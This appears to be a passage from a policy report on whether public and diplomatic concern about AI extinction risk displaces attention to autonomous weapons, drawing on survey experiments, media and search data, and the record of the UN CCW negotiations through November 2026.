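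The treaty banning nuclear weapons also did not disarm anyone. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of that reduction came before the humanitarian conferences, as the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow negotiated over strategic stability. Supporters hope that the ban will slowly make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did for landmines, and they may be right. For advanced AI that would be a slow remedy, because the danger lies with a few developers, who could continue if their governments refused to sign.

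## Experiments and attention data on whether one risk displaces another

Survey experiments can test whether the distraction argument holds for individual readers. Researchers can randomly assign some people to read news about extinction, then use the other participants' worry about AI's other dangers to estimate the missing *A\**, which here is how much the readers would have worried about those dangers without the news.

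### Reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

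One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms to society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that any difference in the answers would come from the content, not the writing.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February study asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome ("capability"). Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question ran two things together, so in May they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The June study asked all three questions. These are the average changes that the extinction headlines produced:

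| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
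| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make immediate harms seem less likely; if anything, those ratings rose, though only the February increase is statistically clear.

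If the fall of 0.42 in May is real, it is a form of distraction, because people still expected the immediate harms but thought they would matter less. The larger June study did not reproduce it. The June p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's seem unlikely. But the May sample was half British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them, so the May result deserves another test.

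Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and the two as about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

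That is fair within limits, but the rating scales measure concern rather than priority, because a participant could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten. The experiment also captures the effect of five headlines, not three years of coverage. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are ones such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the result applies to civilians killed in war only by analogy.

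### Messages that compete by design

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used a forced-choice survey to ask 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. The average respondent therefore saw each message about three times.

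Jobs was the top-ranked theme, with children close behind, and the three messages about children performed most evenly. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth out of six.

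The survey can't show how much more a message about jobs would achieve, because its scores only rank the messages against each other. A score of zero means that people picked a message as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling. The scores don't predict how many people would sign anything, and one message would have come first even if all 18 had been useless. The survey also doesn't test displacement, because nobody measured whether seeing one message changed a respondent's concern about another danger.

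The researchers have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work at the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously, count themselves among the AI safety community, and want a strategy that leads to rules against catastrophe. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to win measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. A finding that everyday harms mobilise people suits that plan, but it is unwelcome news for colleagues who have spent years warning about extinction.

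If campaigners follow this advice, people who care about catastrophe will put more effort into publicising present harms, the opposite of the distraction that critics fear. This wouldn't necessarily help the humanitarian cause, because those harms occur at home and at work. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that the plan could stop at shallow measures such as parental controls.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

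No published experiment appears to have compared a message about autonomous weapons or the law of war with one about loss of control. The American survey's theme of weapons of mass destruction is the closest in wording, but it concerns a different kind of weapon and does not cover who is accountable for a strike.

The closest evidence on attitudes comes from a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Contrary to their expectation, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who saw AI as riskier supported its military use more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after controlling for factors such as hawkishness and the perceived benefits of AI. The association also held for a defence system that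 destroys enemy units without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

This finding casts doubt on the assumption that general fear of AI will turn into support for a weapons treaty. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is powerful may want their own army to have it before someone else's does. Another possibility is that a high risk score only reflects a belief that AI is important. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it measured everything at once and didn't assign respondents anything to read. Its risk scale also combines existential threats and loss of control over people's lives with unemployment and the manipulation of voters. By contrast, moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system, although it was barely related to support for military AI overall.

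Researchers could run the missing experiment cheaply by randomly assigning people to read about an autonomous strike that killed civilians, a model that escaped its developer's control, or something unrelated to AI. Each participant would then divide ten euros of real money among a campaign for a weapons treaty, a campaign for limits on advanced AI, and themselves. If people who read the escape story gave less to the weapons campaign than people who read the unrelated article, the story would have displaced concern in a way that a rating scale can't show. Participants would need the option of keeping the money, because otherwise any gain for one campaign would have to come out of the other.

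### Indicators from 2023

Before anyone had run experiments, the main evidence was an analysis that Erich Grunewald published in 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues relied when they judged the distraction argument unsupported. Grunewald worked in AI governance and described that work as closer to the existential-risk side. The analysis used five indicators:

| Indicator | Period | What Grunewald found | Main weakness |
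|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | June to November 2023 | Biden's executive order and bills in Congress covered present harms, but three of four risk roundtables at Bletchley concerned existential risk | Nobody knows what officials would otherwise have done |
| Google searches | January 2022 to late 2023 | For most of 14 topics, no detectable effect of interest in extinction | Other events may move both kinds of search |
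| Twitter/X followers | Late 2022 to late 2023 | Advocates on present harms gained followers faster | A public quarrel can raise both sides' profiles |
| Foundation grants | 2019 to 2023 | Three groups working on present harms kept winning grants | Funders may have decided before the debate began |
| Environmentalism | Recent decades | Little sign that climate change distracted from air pollution | An analogy, not a measurement |

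Grunewald thought each indicator was weak, but that together they gave some reason to doubt that distraction had occurred so far. The indicators cover the first months of a debate that is now more than three years old, and four of the five have nothing to do with weapons.

The exception is the search data, which included "lethal autonomous weapons". Grunewald estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches for existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. For autonomous weapons, the estimate was +0.1 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.30, so Grunewald detected no effect in either direction. In a simple before-and-after comparison, however, searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5 standard deviations once extinction was in the news, the largest drop among the 14 topics, while searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0.

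Crowding out could explain that drop, but so could an event that raised weapons searches early in 2023, after which interest faded. The statistical model can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that nothing apart from general interest in AI influences both searches for extinction and searches for the other topic. A single speech that mentioned both killer robots and human extinction would violate that assumption.

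Search data covering a longer period suggests that extinction may never have drawn much attention. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared, but remained very low throughout, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. A single phrase is a crude measure, since people may search for the same worry in other words. Still, the public seems to have reacted more to the teenager's death than to any warning about human extinction.

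### Newer counts of news and legislation

The distraction argument assumes that the supply of attention is fixed, and news coverage bears on that assumption. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those that contained both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "crisis". Their share rose 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and rose especially sharply after 2022. The filter is loose, since it would count an article about a chatbot and a banking crisis, and a business newspaper doesn't represent the whole press. But coverage of AI's dangers clearly grew, so one of these dangers could gain coverage without another losing any. The newspaper as a whole did not grow 25-fold, so these articles took space from other coverage, which could have included reporting on wars.

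Extinction does not seem to have taken up much of the new coverage. When Shen sorted the recurring topics into seven standard categories of AI risk, the category that includes loss of control received no weight. The newspaper did cover the subject, and one article was about a famous scientist's fear of human extinction, but it never dominated a topic. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of the North American articles in its sample and 9.0% of the European ones, compared with about half for risks to society.

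Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles about AI's harms, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% covered malicious use. Another 20.0% covered the safety and failures of AI systems, a category in which left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about the end of civilisation. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles. The figures also combine almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether one category grew as another shrank.

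A subject with less than a tenth of the coverage probably hasn't displaced much reporting on bias or unemployment. But it could have displaced reporting on autonomous weapons, a smaller subject that might never have had a tenth of all coverage. Neither Shen nor Allaham and colleagues can check this, because the classification they both use puts weapons in the same category as fraud and disinformation. A monthly count that separated autonomous weapons from deepfake scams would be more useful here than any of these studies.

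Legislators' documents suggest that both framings got less attention than AI's benefits. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 US state committees on AI that had published one. The committees emphasised AI's benefits and discussed them in more depth than its risks. Eleven discussed discrimination. Two or three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. States don't fight wars, so their silence on weapons is unsurprising, but they can regulate AI companies and some have tried. Since the reports never mentioned extinction, it can't have directly crowded out other topics in them.

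*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reaches a similar view of the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, at which ten of the sixteen witnesses came from industry. It argues that senators took up the witnesses' hopes for the technology, dropped the qualifications, and so pushed present harms aside. This is an interpretation of transcripts, and it can't show what the senators would have discussed with other witnesses. But it points to enthusiasm for AI, rather than concern about another risk, as a possible reason present harms got less attention. If that enthusiasm takes up the time, silencing people who worry about one kind of risk would not free much time for the other.

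### Why readers can't answer for institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The difference matters because an institution can neglect a subject even if no one in it cares less about it.

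A foreign ministry might have two officials who cover AI. If another government announces a summit on loss of control and the minister wants to attend, the officials could spend six weeks on the minister's speech and miss the deadline for a paper on autonomous weapons. Both would still rate their concern about civilian deaths the same as before. An editor with one technology reporter or a foundation with a fixed annual budget can face the same choice. But the summit could also lead to more work on autonomous weapons, if it persuades the minister to hire a third official with time for both subjects.

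Public concern may influence policy less on AI than on issues the public ranks higher. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that rank low with the public. In their polling across five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and other problems. So the opinions of 10,800 people on Prolific, even if measured perfectly, are limited evidence of which negotiations will be scheduled.

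A better test would randomly offer half the members of a large parliament a one-hour briefing on loss of control, and the other half a briefing of the same length on flood defences. Researchers would then count each member's questions, speeches and amendments on autonomous weapons over the next year. Because both briefings take the same time, any difference between the groups would come from the subject. Fewer interventions from the members briefed on loss of control would indicate crowding out, and more would indicate that the catastrophic-risk framing had helped.

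Detecting an average fall of half an intervention with 80% power would take about 250 members in each group if members' yearly totals varied with a standard deviation of two. Only a few parliaments are big enough. Members also talk to each other, which would spread the effect to the comparison group and make it look smaller than it is.

Diplomats are too few to randomise, but researchers could use an event that reached some states and not others. Britain invited only some governments to Bletchley in November 2023. The outcome here could be the person-days that each state's delegation spent at the CCW's expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and the comparison group would be uninvited states that had sent delegations of similar size before. The estimate is

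effect = (invited after − invited before) − (uninvited after − uninvited before)

If invited states went from 12 person-days a year to 10 while uninvited ones went from 11 to 12, the estimated effect would be a loss of three person-days a year. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the summit, which is doubtful. Britain invited states partly for their importance in AI, and such states may have had military reasons to lose interest in limits on weapons. Attendance before 2023 would give some indication of whether the assumption holds. If the invited states were already attending less, the estimate would include a decline that began before the summit.

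## The record of the UN talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced more than a decade of drafts, votes and recorded speeches. These are a good place to look for evidence that concern about catastrophic risk has crowded out humanitarian law, since nobody has measured how many hours diplomats have shifted from autonomous weapons to loss of control over AI. If appeals to catastrophe made humanitarian advocates lose treaty text, some government probably made such an appeal while opposing a limit on weapons.

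### A decade without a mandate to negotiate

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and then held three informal expert meetings. The mandate for these meetings did not indicate the intended outcome, according to PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). The members set up a formal expert group in 2016, as Digital Watch records, and endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

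By the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2022) later argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, because its members lacked a common purpose, decided by consensus and worked without deadlines, and because some participants risked being shut out.

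In 2023 the members gave the group the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments that wanted different things could work on the same draft. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted the rolling text. Delegations spent much of their time on definitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), for instance, describes debates in September 2025 over what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means.

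Meanwhile, the General Assembly put pressure on the group from New York. In December 2024, 166 states voted for its resolution 79/62, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution urged the CCW to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025, but did not start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told CCW members that some states had made the resolution less ambitious beforehand, and so kept formal work on an instrument in Geneva. Russia opposed even this version, and at the committee stage it also voted against ten individual paragraphs. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group.

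The resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots counted 96 participating states and described the event as the first UN meeting in New York specifically about autonomous weapons. The programme, available in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. In den Bosch also briefed delegates on the rolling text; the briefing is available as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Because security had its own place in the programme, participants could raise concerns about an arms race without using time meant for humanitarian questions.

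The Assembly adopted a further resolution, 80/57, in December 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states had supported it in committee a month earlier. The United States and Russia preferred to work under the CCW, where either could block a decision. In autumn 2025 the United States called the CCW's Geneva expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons, and Russia had told the Secretary-General in 2024 that the CCW was the best-suited format.

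### How the elements shrank

A draft final report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 contained the elements. It prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, listed practical measures for human judgement and control, and required testing in realistic conditions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, but criticised it for not banning autonomous weapons that target people. The paper also criticised the draft for dropping a restriction in the December 2025 version, which had limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that restriction, a weapon might strike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is full of civilians by the afternoon.

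On 3 September the chair presented a revised version that cut the text further, removing an entire paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair's explanation. Some delegations had rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph because treaties use it, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that already bind states. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

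The United States and Russia sounded cooperative that morning. The American delegate described the remaining disagreement as "really a technical exercise" and said that the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear when it was describing something else. Delegations also had to remember, the delegate said, that they were not all party to the same treaties. Russia's delegate called the draft "another step in the right direction" and asked for some fine-tuning.

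By the time the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, the text had lost much more than that. Human Rights Watch (2026) attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

| What delegations cut or narrowed | Likely effect | Which framing loses |
|---|---|---|
| References to design and development | The elements apply mainly to finished weapons | Both |
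| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No explicit standard for understanding how a weapon behaves | Both |
| Compliance with all international law, now only IHL | Human rights law, which governs policing, drops out | Humanitarian |
| Ethical considerations | A weapon need only be lawful | Mainly humanitarian |

Design, development and predictability are among the chief concerns of people who fear loss of control. The draft text on these subjects would have served both the humanitarian law and the catastrophic risk framings, but delegations cut it.

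The transcript doesn't show who asked for which cut, because the chair moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening meeting, where delegations could bargain off the record. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari called the result a significant diplomatic breakthrough, since states had agreed on a set of elements at all. Human Rights Watch considered it badly watered down but still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

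### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The group's report went to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Protocols are binding agreements attached to the CCW, which has five, the latest from 2003. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end.

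The Review Conference began with a dispute over when observers could speak. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used them to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that the chair stop them all if any member complained that one had broken the conditions. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that two smaller CCW meetings the week before, on mines and explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting an agenda. On the Monday, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda as well. The United States also objected to the Russian conditions, so the two governments did not agree on everything.

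Delegates eventually got to the mandate, and a clear majority supported Schialer's plan. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording from there:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday 19 November, evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
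| Friday, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
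| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

The conference adopted the last version just before 5 a.m., according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions. They gave up a guaranteed protocol on Friday night to win over Russia and the United States, and by two o'clock they had accepted a text that left open whether the result would be legally binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

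The change of verb probably matters less than the change of object. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's members have agreed only to elaborate "an instrument", by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore still insist at the end that it be voluntary guidelines.

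Most of the detail about the final night comes from Løvold, who openly favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The news reports agree with Løvold's account on the main point. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

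### How many states wanted a treaty

Reports of the conference give very different numbers of supporters, mainly because they count support for different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces one count. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By November, 44 had joined a working paper with the same message, and by the end of the year 46 had supported the idea in one form or another. Another 26 did so in March 2026, many through a statement by the African Group. Four more joined in the GGE's last session, bringing the total to 76.

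| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations in the CCW on the basis of the rolling text (joint statement) |
| November 2025 | 44 | The same (working paper) |
| End of 2025 | 46 | The same (all statements together) |
| 4 September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW members | The same |
| 4 September 2026 | 130 | A binding instrument in general |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | A General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" |
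| Middle of the November conference | 98 | A binding instrument |
| 21 November 2026 | More than 100 | A new law |

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the conference. "More than 100" is the figure the Guardian gave at the end of the conference, as Bot Mutiny relayed it. The two don't conflict, because a few more governments may have declared their support in the last days, or the Guardian may have used the longer list of 130, which includes every position recorded since the monitoring began. That list must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members.

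Although the 163 votes are the largest number, they are the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote for "an instrument" without changing its mind. Even with that wording, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries abstained.

Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the Convention, a state can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who must call a negotiating conference if a majority of members agree. A majority is 65, so the 70 members that support negotiations on the existing text would be enough. But they might not all support this route, and a conference that Russia and the United States attended could run into the same objections.

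### What the adopted elements cover

The elements fit the humanitarian-law framing almost entirely on all four comparison questions. The harm they address is death caused by a weapon. The definition Sari quotes covers only systems that can, without an operator stepping in, attack "in a way that results in loss of life". Taken literally, this could leave out a system that can only injure people or wreck equipment.

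Responsibility for that harm falls on states and their armed forces. The draft of 3 September called for human accountability and a responsible chain of command, and Armenia's delegate welcomed this. Now that the references to design and development are gone, the elements put little pressure on the companies that build the systems, whereas the catastrophic-risk framing starts with developers.

The rules apply mainly when a state reviews a weapon and when its forces use it. The remedies are also humanitarian. States should not use weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and people must exercise judgement and control over the other weapons.

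Earlier drafts covered technology that was "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The adopted definition requires only that weapons and technology operate together. The chair said this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it and suggests the new wording might reach further. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, one program may find the target and another confirm it, and the combination may change from one strike to the next. Under the new wording, software that nobody designed as part of a weapon could count as a component because it can contribute to a strike. States might then have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons.

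That would matter for general-purpose AI models, which weapons reviews otherwise miss. An army that connects such a model to an autonomous targeting network might have to examine how the model behaves. Reviewers would still assess whether the weapon can be used lawfully, not whether the model could escape its developer's control. Sari says it isn't clear that the drafters intended to go this far.

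### Catastrophic concerns in the drafts and speeches

The draft elements address loss of control over the machine in a modest way. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the components of human control in the July draft include the ability to deactivate a weapon and the rule that only a human may change its targets and mission. Neither is among the provisions that Human Rights Watch later reported as cut. But both concern a weapon on a particular mission, and the July draft linked them to compliance with the law of war.

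No provision deals specifically with mass killing. The closest are limits on scale, area, duration and number of engagements, which the same paragraph listed as ways to exercise control. A limit of three strikes per activation, for example, would restrict how many people one mistaken order could kill, but it would not stop an army from activating a thousand such weapons at once.

Proliferation is easier to find in the record, and humanitarian advocates are among those raising it. The ICRC's working paper warns that armed groups may acquire or modify weapons that target people, and that criminals or terrorists may use them. In August, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed to states to act "before these weapons proliferated beyond control". "Beyond control" here refers to weapons spreading from one owner to another, not to a machine disobeying its operator. Under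 the 2019 guiding principles, states should also consider the risks of proliferation and terrorist acquisition when developing such weapons.

Fifteen delegations gave their first reactions to the revised draft on the morning of 3 September. Only Armenia raised a danger of this kind, asking for language on the transfer of autonomous weapons and their possible diversion to other users. No one mentioned escalation, mass killing, superintelligence or extinction. One morning is a small sample, and the chair had asked delegates to be brief and not to list what they wished the text contained. Still, if governments had thought the draft neglected a threat to humanity, this would have been a natural time to say so.

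The UN General Assembly in New York has paid more attention to escalation. In the preamble to resolution 78/241, from December 2023, it expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation to armed groups, alongside humanitarian concerns. The Assembly used these risks as further reasons to regulate autonomous weapons, much as campaigners against nuclear weapons warned of both burned cities and global famine.

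### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

The CCW's expert group covers weapons that strike without a human decision, which leaves out most of the AI that armies use. The General Assembly arranged a separate discussion of military AI in resolution 80/58, and states, companies and civil-society groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges that could not produce binding rules.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a submission prepared for the UN talks on military AI, covers software that helps people choose targets or estimate civilian harm. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put rules and safeguards in place.

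IHL obliges attackers to anticipate and limit the effects of what they use. They can't limit effects they can't anticipate, and simulations and field trials only partly show how a machine-learning system will behave. An army that uses a poorly understood system therefore lacks information it needs to meet this obligation. Withdrawing the system after it fails doesn't solve the problem, because by then the army has tested it on people.

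Another concerns speed, because which precautions are feasible depends partly on how much time attackers have. Human Rights Watch argues that an army should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. For example, a commander who adopts software that produces a hundred targets an hour, with staff to check only ten, has chosen to be short of time.

The remaining argument is that deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive takes qualitative judgement, which a percentage on a screen can't replace. Operators may trust the number anyway, and they often can't find out how the system produced it, so they end up applying the law to information about the battlefield that they can't check.

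The testing argument overlaps considerably with the catastrophic-risk framing, since under both, developers should understand a system before anyone depends on it. Both sometimes apply to the same product. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, within Palantir's Maven targeting platform, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Better tests of such a model could help both a military lawyer and an AI safety researcher, although the lawyer would want to know how often it mistakes a school for a barracks, while the researcher would want to know whether it obeys an order to stop.

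One recommendation does involve a choice about agenda time, because Human Rights Watch asks states to give priority to the military uses of AI that raise the greatest humanitarian concern. In a short meeting, that could have left less time for subjects such as nuclear early warning, and so worked against the catastrophic-risk framing. But military AI also includes logistics and truck maintenance, so the time might equally have come from those.

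Human Rights Watch is more worried about the language of "responsible" military AI, which governments have adopted in several declarations in recent years. It says this abstract language may obscure the duties that states already have under international law and the places where they need new ones. A government that has promised to be responsible can more easily claim that it has already dealt with the subject.

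The General Assembly has handled AI in nuclear command separately. In late 2025 it adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. An error in these systems could kill civilians unlawfully and endanger whole societies, so the topic concerns both humanitarian law and catastrophic risk. This work could not easily have displaced any of the rolling text, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons. The First Committee and many of the same diplomats deal with both nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but the committee's resolution on autonomous weapons still received 163 votes in 2026, seven more than in 2025.

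### What stopped the rules

Neither Russia nor the United States is known to have cited extreme risk in its objections. Russia objected to moving the subject out of the CCW, to negotiations of any kind and to the EU's speaking rights. In 2023 it had told the First Committee that autonomous weapons could outperform human operators, reduce errors and help fight terrorists. The United States questioned the draft's legal accuracy. Both countries preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The US State Department declined to comment on Schialer's proposal.

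The drafts support the same conclusion. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the chair all described the deletions in detail, and none reported that a clause on catastrophe had replaced one on civilians. Organisations concerned with catastrophe did not welcome the outcome either. The Future of Life Institute criticised it, as did Stop Killer Robots.

The timing also makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction crowded out support for a weapons treaty. In December 2021, before ChatGPT existed and seventeen months before the statement on extinction, a majority wanted negotiations and a few military powers prevented them. Five years later, after far more public discussion of catastrophic AI, a majority again wanted negotiations and military powers again prevented them. The number of states ready to negotiate on the existing text rose from 42 to 76 in a year, when crowding out should have made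 it fall or level off. Support might have risen faster without the competition, but it is difficult to see how that would have changed the result, because one determined opponent could block negotiations.

Military interest and the consensus rule together obstructed a binding instrument. Military interest alone doesn't predict opposition, since Stop Killer Robots notes that some of the states behind Brazil's 2025 paper have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Opponents were also a minority of the most active participants. Of the 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. The eight would have needed allies to block an instrument under majority rule, but the consensus rule let them block it simply by withholding agreement.

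As Nature's complaint about racing suggests, a government may refuse limits because it wants to win an AI race, while its diplomats talk only about legal accuracy. These documents can't rule this out, because they contain only the reasons that governments gave, and instructions from capitals are secret. But a fear of losing control of AI, unlike a fear of falling behind a rival, would be a reason to accept limits.

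Crowding out could matter more if the talks move out of the CCW. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, like the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. No state would have a veto in such a process, so progress would depend on how many diplomats, campaigners and donors its supporters could provide. A summit on loss of control might need the same resources.

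## The record of the Security Council and the UN's civilian AI bodies

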